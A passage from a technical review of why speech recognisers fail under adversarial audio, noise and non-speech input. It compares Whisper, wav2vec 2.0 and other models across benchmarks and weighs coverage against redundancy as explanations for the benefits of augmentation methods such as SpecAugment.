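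$$\delta^*_\theta(x)=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell_\theta(x+\delta,y)$$

The perturbation $\delta^*_\theta(x)$ depends on the model's parameters, $\theta$. Whispered speech stays the same when a developer retrains the recogniser, so a collection of whispers can fill a gap permanently. Retraining on $x+\delta^*_\theta(x)$ changes $\theta$, and the worst sounds for the new model may be different. Adversarial training deals with this by repeating the search as the model changes, so it does more than add missing data.

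The missing-data claim can be tested if it is taken to imply that a recogniser trained on attacked recordings will withstand both a fresh search against its new parameters and kinds of attack that its training didn't include. Liao and colleagues' results bear on the second prediction. Ordinary Whisper small had an error rate of 61.06% on PGD recordings. Adversarial training reduced this to 8.69%, not far above the retrained model's 5.72% on unaltered speech. But the training barely helped against the vocoder attack, which it didn't include. The error rate there fell only from 75.43% to 71.26%.

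Even the 8.69% is limited evidence of robustness, because Liao and colleagues computed their attacks on the original model and then played them to the retrained one. Attacks computed on the retrained model itself would probably do more damage. A more demanding test would follow *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, which counts an example as withstood only if the model gets it right under every attack in a pool.

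Rebuilt speech may be another gap in the training data, as defenders of the gap explanation could argue. But then they should say in advance how many kinds of attack training has to cover before new ones stop working. Otherwise, a developer told to add the missing data won't know when to stop.

If models fail under attack because their training data lacks certain sounds, then training on a broader range of ordinary recordings should also lower the error rate under attack for models of the same size and design. Olivier and Raj's comparison is evidence against this, but it relies mainly on one pair of models that differed in more than their training data.

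### Predictive features that people don't perceive

The problem may lie in what models learn rather than in the inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that image classifiers learn patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't notice, and that attackers exploit these patterns.

They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the most damaging change $\delta$ in an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

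$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature helps a model predict the correct output, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features equally, because it only measures how well they predict.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. Each photograph was altered imperceptibly until a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled with that class. To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary photographs with senseless labels. A new classifier trained only on this collection still classified 63.3% of normal, unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and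 10% by guessing. In a harsher version, the wrong label followed a fixed rule, so that all the pictures of one animal, for example, were labelled as the same other animal. Everything visible was then systematically misleading, but the classifier still got 43.7% right. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained information that is valid for real photographs.

If the same is true of speech, adversarial audio is an extreme case of the different-cues view, in which the cues are too faint for people to hear. This would also explain why more data might not help, since recordings in which a faint cue predicts the words correctly only reinforce the model's reliance on it. Broader data would reduce that reliance only if the cue predicted the wrong words in some of the new recordings.

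Other researchers have questioned how much this explanation accounts for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether a model could learn good general representations from non-robust features alone, as it should if they were as useful as natural ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose, which would make them less strange than they sound.

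Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment with similar results but also found a second type of adversarial image, which they call a bug. A bug fools one trained copy of a classifier but not copies that started from different random values, so it can't depend on a pattern they all learned from the data. Weak attacks often produced bugs, while stronger ones relied mostly on features. When the researchers applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while images designed to be bugs went back to the right label 86% of the time.

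By that standard, Carlini and Wagner's fragile recordings look more like bugs. So do those in *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020). In thousands of attempts, no targeted attack transferred between recognisers trained on the same data with the same settings, even when they also shared a random seed. Such similar models ought to have learned similar features. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that targeted attacks generally fail to transfer. Five of its ten attack commands transferred to other recognisers, and it suggests that the earlier attacks were too closely fitted to one model.

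The best evidence for shared features in speech comes from Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They computed targeted attacks at 30 dB on versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, both pretrained on untranscribed speech, and tested them on 12 other recognisers. Six had the same kind of pretraining on the same family of audiobook recordings, and they output between 50 and 81% of the attacker's words. Two had the pretraining but on different or additional recordings, and they output about 20%. The four with no such pretraining output 6 to 8%. Olivier and colleagues think that a whole sentence can transfer only if two models share many features, and that this kind of pretraining makes models more alike. Since the attacks transferred less well when the recordings differed, the similarity seems to come partly from the method and partly from the data.

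## What comparisons between models show about data, size and design

If missing training data explains why speech recognisers fail, two models trained on the same recordings should fail in similar ways, and models trained on more varied recordings should fail less. Few published comparisons isolate the effect of the data well enough to test these predictions.

### Two designs trained on the same audiobooks

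*Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-domain Utterances* (2020) comes closest to a controlled test. It compares two recognisers trained only on LibriSpeech. One was an encoder-decoder model with attention, which lets the decoder use any part of the recording when it predicts each token. The other was a hybrid, an older design in which a neural network scores the possible speech sounds in each short slice of audio and a hidden Markov model combines them into words. The two were about equally accurate on clean audiobooks, with WERs of 4.7% and 5.5%.

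The researchers then ran both models on 39,323 short utterances from the British National Corpus, which are spontaneous British speech recorded on portable tape recorders in the early 1990s. The encoder-decoder output at least 200 characters for 170 of them, and the hybrid did so for none. These long outputs usually repeated the same word or syllable over and over. For many five-second recordings, the encoder-decoder output more than 500 characters, although five seconds of speech contains only about 20 words, or 120 characters.

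The lack of such speech in LibriSpeech hurt both models. In one recording the speaker says "representation what it is anyway proposal representation". The hybrid transcribed this as "ay ay sir r e l m proposal revision", with only "proposal" correct. The encoder-decoder produced "fishin" and then dozens of repetitions of "hm" and "hu". Both models had the same training gap, so it can explain why both failed but not why only the encoder-decoder kept repeating itself.

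The likely reason is that a hybrid moves through the recording slice by slice and has to stop when the audio ends, whereas an encoder-decoder stops only when it produces an end marker. In the runaway example, the encoder-decoder's attention stayed on one stretch near the end of the audio. A second encoder-decoder, from another research group, had a much better WER on LibriSpeech (2.7%) but still produced 95 of these long transcripts. A CTC model that uses attention in its encoder produced 34. The researchers attribute the long transcripts to attention, which fits all four results, though the models also differed in their language models and output tokens.

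Either of two changes to the program removed most of the 170 runaway transcripts without any new recordings. Dropping its bonus for longer candidate transcripts left only 11, but raised WER on LibriSpeech to 6.7%. Predicting the transcript's length from the audio and cutting off anything beyond 1.3 times that length left 10 without raising WER on LibriSpeech, though the shortened transcripts were presumably still wrong.

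Runaway transcripts affected only 0.4% of the utterances, but a few can account for much of the average WER. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured a WER of 60.7% for a Malay version of Whisper on real Malaysian speech. Leaving out the roughly 1% of clips with long repetitions lowered it to 33.9%.

### Many models on one benchmark

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 20 recognisers in 114 scenarios. The scenarios include foreign and regional accents, dinner parties, meetings, background noise, echo, synthetic voices, filters, special effects such as raised pitch or faster tempo, and adversarial attacks.

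Some distortions are much harsher than others, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. It takes the rise in WER over clean speech and divides it by an estimate of how much worse the recording sounds. Apart from a scale factor, the score for scenario $s$ is

$$\text{NWERD}_s=\frac{\text{WER}_s-\text{WER}_{\text{clean}}}{D_s}$$

where $D_s$ is the estimated loss of quality. The initials stand for normalised WER degradation. Errors on recordings that sound good therefore count for more. On accented Spanish, the WER of NVIDIA's Canary was 205 points higher than on clean speech, which became a score of 700. An attack produces different sound for each model, so there the benchmark uses the plain rise in WER.

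The quality estimates average two automatic measures, one of which, PESQ, is poorly suited to some distortions. PESQ compares the altered recording with the original, and it rated speech slowed by an eighth as about as degraded as speech in white noise of equal strength, though few listeners would agree. The second measure rated the slowed speech as far less degraded, but the average probably still gives too little weight to errors on slowed speech.

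The table gives results for seven of the English models. Lower is better throughout.

| Model | Parameters | Special effects | All ordinary distortions | Attack: one sound for all recordings | Attack: a sound for each recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 2.8 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet, transducer | 1,100 million | 6.4 | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
| Parakeet, CTC | 1,100 million | 9.6 | 15.9 | 8.4 | 71.2 |
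| Canary | 1,000 million | 15.0 | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 317 million | 20.3 | 33.5 | 7.0 | 41.0 |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 22.5 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 million | 24.1 | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

Whisper large coped best with ordinary distortions, although it ranked tenth on the Open ASR Leaderboard. Canary, which led that leaderboard, came fifth on these distortions and was much more sensitive than Whisper to echo and to changes of speed and pitch. But the Parakeet transducer did better than Whisper large on basic audio processing, which includes filters that remove high or low frequencies, scoring 8.7 against 12.7 (lower is better). Whisper base scored 88.8, far worse than wav2vec 2.0 large at 39.5.

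When Shah and colleagues computed a separate attack for each recording, the ranking of Whisper large and wav2vec 2.0 large reversed. WER rose by an average of 53.6 points for Whisper and 31.1 for wav2vec 2.0. The reversal comes entirely from the TED talks, where WER rose by 63.6 points for Whisper and 17.9 for wav2vec 2.0. On LibriSpeech, the increases were nearly equal, at 43.6 and 44.3 points. The result therefore gives only limited support for treating adversarial audio as a separate problem.

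That result is strange because this version of wav2vec 2.0 was trained only on audiobooks, and a lack of similar training data should, if anything, have made it weaker on TED talks. Shah and colleagues note the pattern but don't explain it. The search for harmful sounds may have worked less well there. When the same sound was added to every recording, Whisper large was again the more robust of the two.

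### Size, hours and design

Shah and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more robust, while hours of training data seemed to matter little. CTC models did best under attack, and transducers did best on ordinary distortions. Transducers process the sound in order, as CTC models do, but also use the text they have produced so far.

These correlations can't isolate a cause, because size, data and design vary together. Many of the CTC models were pretrained on untranscribed speech and then fine-tuned on audiobooks, while the encoder-decoders Whisper and Canary learned from very large transcribed collections. The two Parakeet models in the table are the only pair that differ in little besides design, since they have the same developer and size and similar training data. The CTC version scored 15.9 on ordinary distortions and the transducer 15.0. Under attack, the CTC version's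 WER rose by 71.2 points and the transducer's by 69.1, so the supposed advantage of CTC models doesn't appear in this pair.

The figures for training hours are also hard to compare, because they count transcribed and untranscribed speech alike. HuBERT large is listed with 60,000 hours, although it learned to transcribe from only 960. The English-only Whisper models are listed with 563,000 hours, which seems to include the 125,000 hours of translated foreign speech. Nine of the models are versions of Whisper, with similar hours but between 39 million and 1,550 million parameters. The small ones do badly despite being trained on so much speech, so hours look unimportant in any comparison that ignores model size.

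Comparisons within a family of models are more useful. Larger versions of Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 were more robust than smaller ones, but the larger HuBERT was not. The two large wav2vec 2.0 models have the same size and basic design, but different training. The first was trained only on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, while the second had 60,000 hours of speech and a further round of training on transcripts that a model had generated. The second scored 33.5 on ordinary distortions, against 42.4 for the first (lower is better), so more data probably helped, though the extra round of training may have helped too. The second did worse under adversarial attack, where its error rose by 41.0 points, against 31.1 for the first.

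Differences between groups of speakers don't clearly point to a shortage of data either. The multilingual models were generally less robust in Spanish than in English, as expected if they had less Spanish training data. But these and the other models made more errors on women's voices in audiobooks and more on men's in TED talks, Common Voice and meetings. A general shortage of women's or men's voices in the training data wouldn't explain both results.

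### Guessing what a model was trained on

Whisper large scored 2.8 on special effects, although its developers hadn't deliberately trained it on altered pitch or tempo. Shah and colleagues infer that its corpus probably included music, film soundtracks and speech from many acoustic settings, which public datasets may not represent well. They recommend collecting similar data.

Whisper's success may mean that its training data included the relevant speech. But it is circular to infer the data from the success and then use the data to explain the success, so this inference is no evidence that missing data causes recognition failures. Only a search of OpenAI's unreleased corpus could confirm that the speech was there.

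The smaller Whisper models also cast doubt on the inference. Whisper base was trained on the same corpus as Whisper large, but it scored 22.5 on special effects, worse than Canary and close to wav2vec 2.0 large. Training on that corpus wasn't enough for a model of that size to do well on special effects.

Nearly every comparison between commercial recognisers is open to the same circular reasoning, because their training data is undisclosed. Developers could report what their corpora contain without publishing any audio. Outside researchers can instead train models on public recordings, as in the comparison on British speech, though rarely at Whisper's scale.

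A model's outputs occasionally reveal something about its training data, regardless of how well the model performs. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński et al., 2025) reports that Whisper often transcribed recordings without speech as "thanks for watching" and sometimes as "subtitles by the amara org community". Amara is a subtitling service, and its name could not have come from recordings of traffic or barking. The phrases are good evidence that Whisper learned from video captions, but they don't show whether those videos contained speech with altered pitch.

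### Text where nobody is speaking

Text that a recogniser invents is usually called a hallucination. It is easy to identify in audio without speech, because the correct transcript is empty. Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such files, including animal noises, machinery, artificial noise and plain silence. It wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the invented transcripts.

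Other researchers report much higher rates for the same model. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) found that the model produced output for 99.97% of 8,732 short recordings of city sounds. They counted any output, whereas Barański and colleagues ignored transcripts containing only punctuation. Zolkepli counted both ways on 42 recordings of faint background noise and got 61.9% for words and 100% for any output. Settings probably matter as well, because OpenAI's own program has checks for silence that other software for running Whisper leaves out.

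Invented text also appears in transcripts of real speech. According to Zolkepli and Wang and colleagues, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection that includes people with aphasia, an impaired ability to speak that is often caused by a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or claimed a false authority. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses, so people with aphasia were more exposed to these errors.

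The lack of these sounds in the training data doesn't explain the results well. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 recordings to different lengths. Whisper invented text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. Depending on the length, only 18 to 31% of the invented texts matched Whisper's output for the original recording. If Whisper failed because a particular noise was missing from its training data, the length of the recording shouldn't matter so much. The length itself might be unfamiliar, although Whisper always processes 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings with silence. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) takes the effect of length as a sign that the way the decoder builds up its text is partly responsible.

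Whisper's corpus also included audio without speech, which Radford and colleagues used to teach the model to detect speech, although they sampled it less often. The captions suggest that the trouble comes instead from data that was present. Subtitlers often put their credits, or a line of thanks, over closing music. A model trained on enough of these captions learns that music without speech can have a transcript, and more recordings with the same fault would only strengthen that association.

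Design may matter too. A CTC model can label every slice of a recording as blank, so it can easily output an empty transcript. Wang and colleagues found that one such model, Conformer-CTC, produced text for only 13.52% of the city sounds, compared with 99.97% for Whisper, though the two models were trained on different data. The encoder-decoder trained on LibriSpeech produced runaway transcripts on British speech, but it did not produce garbled text on digital silence or white noise. So an encoder-decoder design is not enough on its own to make a model produce text for silence.

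Newer systems also transcribe noise as speech. Xu and colleagues tested several recognisers built on large language models on their own set of noise recordings. Fun-ASR produced text for 29.3% of the files, and Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25.2%, although Seed-ASR had been very accurate on whispered Mandarin. The researchers' own model, which estimates how unreliable the sound is, produced text for 4.5%.

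### Teaching a recogniser to write nothing

If missing training data causes these failures, a possible remedy is to train on non-speech recordings with empty transcripts. Public speech corpora contain few of these. Zolkepli found that Whisper invented or repeated text on 54.70% of clips sampled from AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube audio, but on only 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, whose podcasts and videos had been cut to the parts with speech.

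Zolkepli argues that recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts also invent text, because their developers filter out the invented text and with it any example of when to output nothing. This is plausible, but Zolkepli tested none of those models. Wang and colleagues mention contrary evidence from Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained on Whisper's transcripts, whose developers found it less prone than Whisper to inventing text in long recordings.

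Adding non-speech recordings to the training data makes a model output text less often, sometimes even when there is speech to transcribe. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper's whole decoder on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. The model then produced text for only 0.01% of the city sounds, but its word error rate (WER) on audiobooks was 100%, apparently because it had stopped transcribing speech too.

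They got a much better result by changing less of the model. Each layer of Whisper's decoder has 20 attention heads, parallel units that pick out different parts of the earlier text. Switching off three of them in every layer cut the rate of invented text from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised WER on clean audiobooks from 2.12% to 3.57%. Fine-tuning only those three heads on the non-speech recordings cut the rate to 15.51%, with a WER of 2.19%. Fine-tuning on the same recordings therefore either ruined the model or mostly repaired it, depending on which parameters the researchers updated.

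Zolkepli tried to train the model to transcribe speech as well as to output nothing when there is none. Zolkepli made 22,845 training clips of a synthetic voice saying phrases from lists of those Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching". The experiment compared 33 pairs of fine-tuned models. Both models in a pair had the same settings and the same mixture of speech and non-speech recordings, but only one was also trained on the synthetic clips.

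When fine-tuned without the spoken phrases, the models that stayed accurate on audiobooks still wrote words for 80 to 98% of real recordings without a voice, compared with 99.9% before fine-tuning. Their success at transcribing the phrases when somebody did say them also fell, from 69.8% to between 54 and 60%. Adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases in 32.

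The model that Zolkepli rates best wrote words for 47.8% of the recordings without a voice and transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases correctly. Its WER on audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, just above the 4.0% limit that Zolkepli uses elsewhere for an acceptable model, and its accuracy across 58 languages fell. Some of the gain on spoken phrases may have come from training on speech from the same synthesisers that produced the test clips.

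It isn't clear whether the phrases themselves caused the difference. Adding them also cut the share of training clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47% and gave the model thousands of extra clips of speech in many languages. Zolkepli regards the change in proportions as part of how the method works. Testing whether the particular phrases matter would require adding the same number of clips of other speech instead, in the same languages and voices.

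Researchers can also reduce invented text without retraining. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that the activations in Whisper's encoder already contain information that helps predict when the model will invent text. Using this information to shift the activations cut the rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33% for Whisper large-v3, and from 72.63% to 14.11% for Whisper small, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. If the encoder already captures much of the relevant information, the fault lies at least partly in how the rest of the model uses it.

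A simpler remedy is to remove the non-speech before Whisper receives it. Barański and colleagues added various sounds before and after short spoken sentences, and Whisper had a WER of 104.8% on the resulting audio. A program that detects speech and discards everything else reduced this to 8.0%. Deleting repetitions and commonly invented phrases from the transcript instead reduced it to 17.1%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 6.5%. But Wang and colleagues cite a result in which a later version of the same speech detector correctly classified only 61% of a set of environmental sounds.

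### Whisper as the first stage of a larger system

Many recent systems take in speech and produce an answer instead of a transcript. Some are pipelines, in which a recogniser transcribes the speech and a language model works from the text. Others are end-to-end speech language models, which process the sound directly. Billa (2026) compared the two kinds in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, using synthetic speech mixed with babble, the sound of many people talking at once.

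When background babble was as loud as the speech (0 dB), a pipeline that started with Whisper large-v3 lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy across several tasks. The end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and answering commonsense questions. On the film reviews, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was two points more accurate than the pipeline with clean audio but 5.6 points less accurate with babble.

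Billa attributes the pipeline's robustness to Whisper's large and varied corpus. The comparison can't establish that, because the systems differ in much more than their training data, and Google hasn't disclosed Gemini's. Results for Qwen2-Audio, another end-to-end model, make the explanation harder to accept. Its developers built its audio encoder from Whisper large-v3, so it started with much of what Whisper had learned from that corpus, but it lost more accuracy than the pipeline on both tasks.

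The tasks also measure transcription only indirectly. On clean speech, a pipeline with the much smaller Whisper small scored within a point of one with Whisper large-v3 on all three multiple-choice tasks that don't depend on tone of voice. A language model can evidently classify a review as favourable from a transcript with several wrong words, so the pipeline may have mistranscribed much of the noisy speech without losing many points.

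## Training on unnatural spectra and its effect on other distortions

A developer who wants a recogniser to cope with whispers or dinner parties can record more of them, but it is cheaper to distort the recordings already in the training set. Developers often do this in ways that produce unnatural spectra, for example by deleting whole bands of frequencies. Almost nobody will speak to the recogniser through such a filter, so it isn't obvious why training on the distorted recordings should help.

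### Coverage and redundancy

One possibility is that the damage resembles distortion in the speech the recogniser will later process. *A Study of Enhancement, Augmentation, and Autoencoder Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes augmentation as moving recordings from the conditions of the training data towards those of use. It recommends augmentation where the distortion is easy to simulate. Noise is the most common example. In *ASR Under Noise* (2025), training on noisy speech made Whisper substantially more robust to noise in Sundanese and Javanese, especially in its larger versions.

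Deleted bands can work this way too, because some resemble faults in real recordings. A microphone or a low sampling rate can remove the high frequencies, and a bad internet connection can drop short stretches of a call. *Masked Autoencoders as Universal Speech Enhancer* (2026), a paper on cleaning up speech, blanks out parts of the spectrogram to imitate these two faults.

The other possibility is that deleting bands stops the model from depending on any one of them. Suppose a low-frequency cue and a high-frequency cue each identify a word. A model that has learned only the low cue makes few errors on ordinary recordings, so training on them does little to teach it the high one. If the program deletes the low frequencies from half of the recordings, the model does badly on that half until it learns the high cue as well. When traffic noise later masks the low frequencies, the model can still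 use the high cue, even though it never trained on traffic noise.

The two possibilities, coverage and redundancy, make different predictions. Let $g$ be the distortion used in training and $h$ the one used in the test. The gain from training on $g$ is

$$\Delta_{g\to h}=\text{WER}_h(\text{ordinary training})-\text{WER}_h(\text{training with }g)$$

If training on a distortion $g$ only provides coverage, the gain on another distortion $h$ will be large when $h$ resembles $g$ and close to zero otherwise. If it provides redundancy, recognition should also improve on distortions very different from $g$, as long as they leave some useful part of the spectrum intact. To test for redundancy, researchers therefore need to use distortions left out of training and define "resembles" before they see the results.

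### How SpecAugment alters a recording

*SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, describes the best-known way of training on damaged spectra. The method has three steps, all applied to the spectrogram rather than the waveform, which makes it fast enough to damage each recording differently every time the model trains on it.

1. Time warping treats the spectrogram as a picture. The program picks a random point along the time axis and moves it left or right by up to 80 columns (0.8 seconds), which stretches the speech on one side and squeezes it on the other.
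2. Frequency masking picks a random width $f$ between 0 and a limit $F$, then a random starting channel, and overwrites $f$ neighbouring channels for the whole length of the recording.
3. Time masking does the same to neighbouring columns, across all frequencies.

Park and colleagues' stronger setting for audiobooks applies two frequency masks, each up to 27 channels wide ($F=27$), to a spectrogram of 80 channels. Suppose the first mask hides channels 11 to 30 and the second hides channels 51 to 62, for a total of 32. If the channels cover 0 to 8,000 hertz on the usual mel scale, the first mask removes roughly 300 to 1,100 hertz, where many vowels have their lowest formant, and the second removes about 2,700 to 4,100 hertz. The average mask width is 13.5 channels, so two masks hide about 27 channels on average, or slightly fewer because they can overlap. At most they hide 54, about two thirds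 of the channels.

SpecAugment first shifts the spectrogram so that its average value is zero, then writes zeros into the masked channels, so each masked region has average loudness and no detail. A band-stop filter would instead leave a band of very low values. A network could learn to ignore perfectly flat regions without learning anything about near-silent bands. Success on masked spectrograms therefore wouldn't guarantee success on filtered speech, even though people often describe SpecAugment as training on missing frequencies.

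### Gains on ordinary speech

SpecAugment greatly improved accuracy on standard tests. The table gives word error rates for Park and colleagues' encoder-decoder model without a separate language model.

| Test set | Without SpecAugment | With SpecAugment |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| LibriSpeech, harder recordings | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Telephone calls (Switchboard) | 11.2% | 7.2% |
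| Telephone calls (CallHome) | 21.6% | 14.6% |

The best earlier system, a hybrid, had an error rate of 7.5% on the harder LibriSpeech recordings.

Park and colleagues tested each step by leaving it out, using a smaller model with one time mask and one frequency mask. With all three steps, the error rate on the harder recordings was 10.0%. It rose to 10.1% without time warping, 10.9% without time masking and 11.0% without frequency masking. Frequency masking, which damages the spectrum, therefore helped about as much as time masking, and time warping helped little.

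All the test recordings were ordinary audiobooks and telephone calls, so none of these tests involved a distortion that the researchers had kept out of training. The gains could come from redundancy, but a simpler explanation is that random masks make it harder for a large network to memorise recordings it is trained on many times. Park and colleagues describe SpecAugment as turning overfitting into underfitting. Their networks no longer fitted even the training data closely, so larger networks and longer training became worthwhile.

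If the masks mainly prevent memorisation, they should help most when there is little data, and broadly they do. Ibaraki and Chiang (2026), in *Error Rate is Not Enough*, fine-tuned a version of wav2vec 2.0 on different amounts of LibriSpeech. Masking lowered WER from 24.4% to 18.7% with one hour of speech, but only from 6.0% to 5.5% with a hundred hours. With five hours, however, it raised WER from 10.1% to 10.9%.

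Masking can also help when the training set is large. *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) compared it with the established practice of adding noise and simulated room echo, on a large Google dataset covering several kinds of speech. Masking generally did better. Applying both to the same recordings did worse than noise and echo alone, but training on a mix of masked recordings and noisy ones did better. The test sets again represent the kinds of speech Google wanted to recognise, so the result is stronger evidence that masking is useful in practice than that it works because of redundancy.

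### A test on noises and microphones left out of training

A more direct test comes from Oglic and colleagues, whose general account of augmentation as a cloud of altered copies used filtered speech with white noise. They trained a recogniser on Aurora-4, a standard test of robustness. Its basic training set consists of clean speech recorded with one good microphone. The test recordings include speech from other microphones and six kinds of noise (cars, babble, restaurants, streets, airports and trains) at SNRs between 5 and 15 dB. The researchers used none of those noises in training. Instead they made four kinds of altered copy:

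- speech with random noise added at low frequencies;
- speech with a dip cut into the spectrum at 0 hertz and another at a random point between 5,000 and 8,000 hertz;
- speech passed through one of eight wide filters, which keep one broad region and remove the rest;
- speech with the simulated echo of one of three rooms.

They also added white noise to the last three kinds, at SNRs between 8 and 32 dB, to fill the places where the filters had removed speech. The table compares the resulting model with one trained only on the clean speech and one trained on noises and microphones chosen to match the test.

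| Training data | Clean, same microphone | Noisy, same microphone | Clean, other microphones | Noisy, other microphones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech only | 1.96% | 18.91% | 19.47% | 40.46% | 26.98% |
| Clean speech and altered copies | 2.54% | 6.30% | 8.03% | 15.88% | 10.26% |
| Noises and microphones matching the test | 2.32% | 4.38% | 4.30% | 12.73% | 7.80% |

Training on the altered copies closed 87% of the gap in error rate between the first model and the third, without any recordings of streets or restaurants. Oglic and colleagues report an improvement of more than 150% because they divide the reduction in errors by the new error rate. Dividing by the original rate, as is usual, gives a 62% reduction.

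That is the best evidence here that artificial sounds can prepare a recogniser for natural ones absent from its training data. It is weaker evidence for redundancy, because the altered copies were fairly similar to the test sounds. White noise differs from traffic, but both are added noise. Microphones differ mainly in which frequencies they pick up, and the researchers designed the wide filters with those differences in mind.

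They also retrained the model with each kind of copy left out in turn, starting from a training set that had all four kinds plus speech with plain white noise. Leaving out the wide filters raised the error rate on clean speech from other microphones from 7.79% to 12.29%, but hardly changed it for noisy speech from the original microphone (6.35% against 6.49%). This is the expected result if each kind of copy helps mainly with the distortions it resembles. Leaving out low-frequency noise raised the error rate in babble with the original microphone from 6.58% to 9.86%, while the average for noisy speech from other microphones fell slightly.

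The results for the copies with two dips fit the redundancy explanation better. Leaving these copies out raised the average error rate from 10.55% to 11.36%, and accuracy fell on noisy speech from both the original microphone and the others. Street and restaurant noise doesn't cut dips in the spectrum at random points above 5,000 hertz, so it's hard to see what real conditions these copies could have covered. White noise can't easily account for their effect, since the copies with plain white noise were still in the training set, and leaving those out instead made the model slightly better. However, the effect is less than one percentage point, and two training runs of the same network can differ by a few tenths of a point by chance.

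Oglic and colleagues didn't report the most useful comparison, a model trained on only clean speech and white noise, so their results don't show how much of the fall from 26.98% to 10.26% required unnatural spectra.

Another experiment, on meeting recordings, also points towards coverage. After training on speech from headsets, the model had an error rate of 85.0% on the same kind of meeting recorded with a distant microphone. Training with the altered copies reduced this to 59.3%. The copies included simulated echo, and echo is a major reason distant speech is hard to recognise.

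### SpecAugment on the same test

Oglic and colleagues then tried SpecAugment on Aurora-4, using a simpler network that takes a spectrogram as input. With the usual preprocessing, the network trained on clean speech had an average error rate of 19.12%. Their own altered copies reduced that to 13.42%. The rate was 19.69% with one version of SpecAugment and 21.39% with another.

If hiding random bands teaches a model to use whatever bands remain, it should have helped with at least some of the noises, but it apparently didn't. This is evidence against redundancy as a general explanation, though weaker than it appears from the figures. The network processed only 11 columns of the spectrogram at a time, so a time mask, which could be 10 columns wide, could hide nearly the whole input. Park and colleagues' model could use the rest of the sentence to infer what was missing. Oglic and colleagues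 similarly suggest that SpecAugment works by preventing recurrent networks from memorising sequences, and so does little for a network without memory. They also used a single frequency mask of up to 16 of 64 channels, milder than Park and colleagues' two masks of up to 27 of 80.

Oglic and colleagues also added noise to every altered copy, whereas SpecAugment adds none. Most of the test recordings were noisy, so this difference alone could explain why one method worked and the other failed.

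### Keeping only the strongest parts

Deleting parts of the spectrum without adding noise *can* improve recognition in noise, depending on which parts are deleted. Tóth, Kovács and Van Compernolle (2018), in *A Perceptually Inspired Data Augmentation Method for Noise Robust CNN Acoustic Models*, also trained on Aurora-4's clean speech. Their program finds the parts of the spectrogram likely to survive noise. One version looks for local peaks of energy, and another roughly estimates which components dominate their surroundings. The program always keeps these parts and discards the others at random, choosing afresh each time. The method reduced WER by 22 to 25%.

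Oglic and colleagues' copies reduced errors by 30% in their spectrogram-based network. Tóth and colleagues got a broadly similar benefit with no noise in training, though they used a different network, so the comparison is loose. Their model trained on spectra full of holes and improved in traffic and babble, as redundancy would predict, but coverage could also explain the improvement because the holes weren't random. Noise buries the faintest parts of speech first, so a spectrogram without those parts has lost much the same information as a noisy one. On this view, the method simulates the effect of noise without using any.

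I think the defender is probably right in this case. It shows that the word "similar" is ambiguous, because two distortions can look nothing alike on a spectrogram and still remove the same cues.

Abdullah and colleagues found that recognisers failed when a recording lost its faintest components. Tóth and colleagues' training method deliberately removes faint components, so an experiment could test whether it makes a recogniser robust to this removal as well as to noise. If it did, that would suggest that ordinary training leaves models dependent on details they don't need.

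### What to put in the gaps

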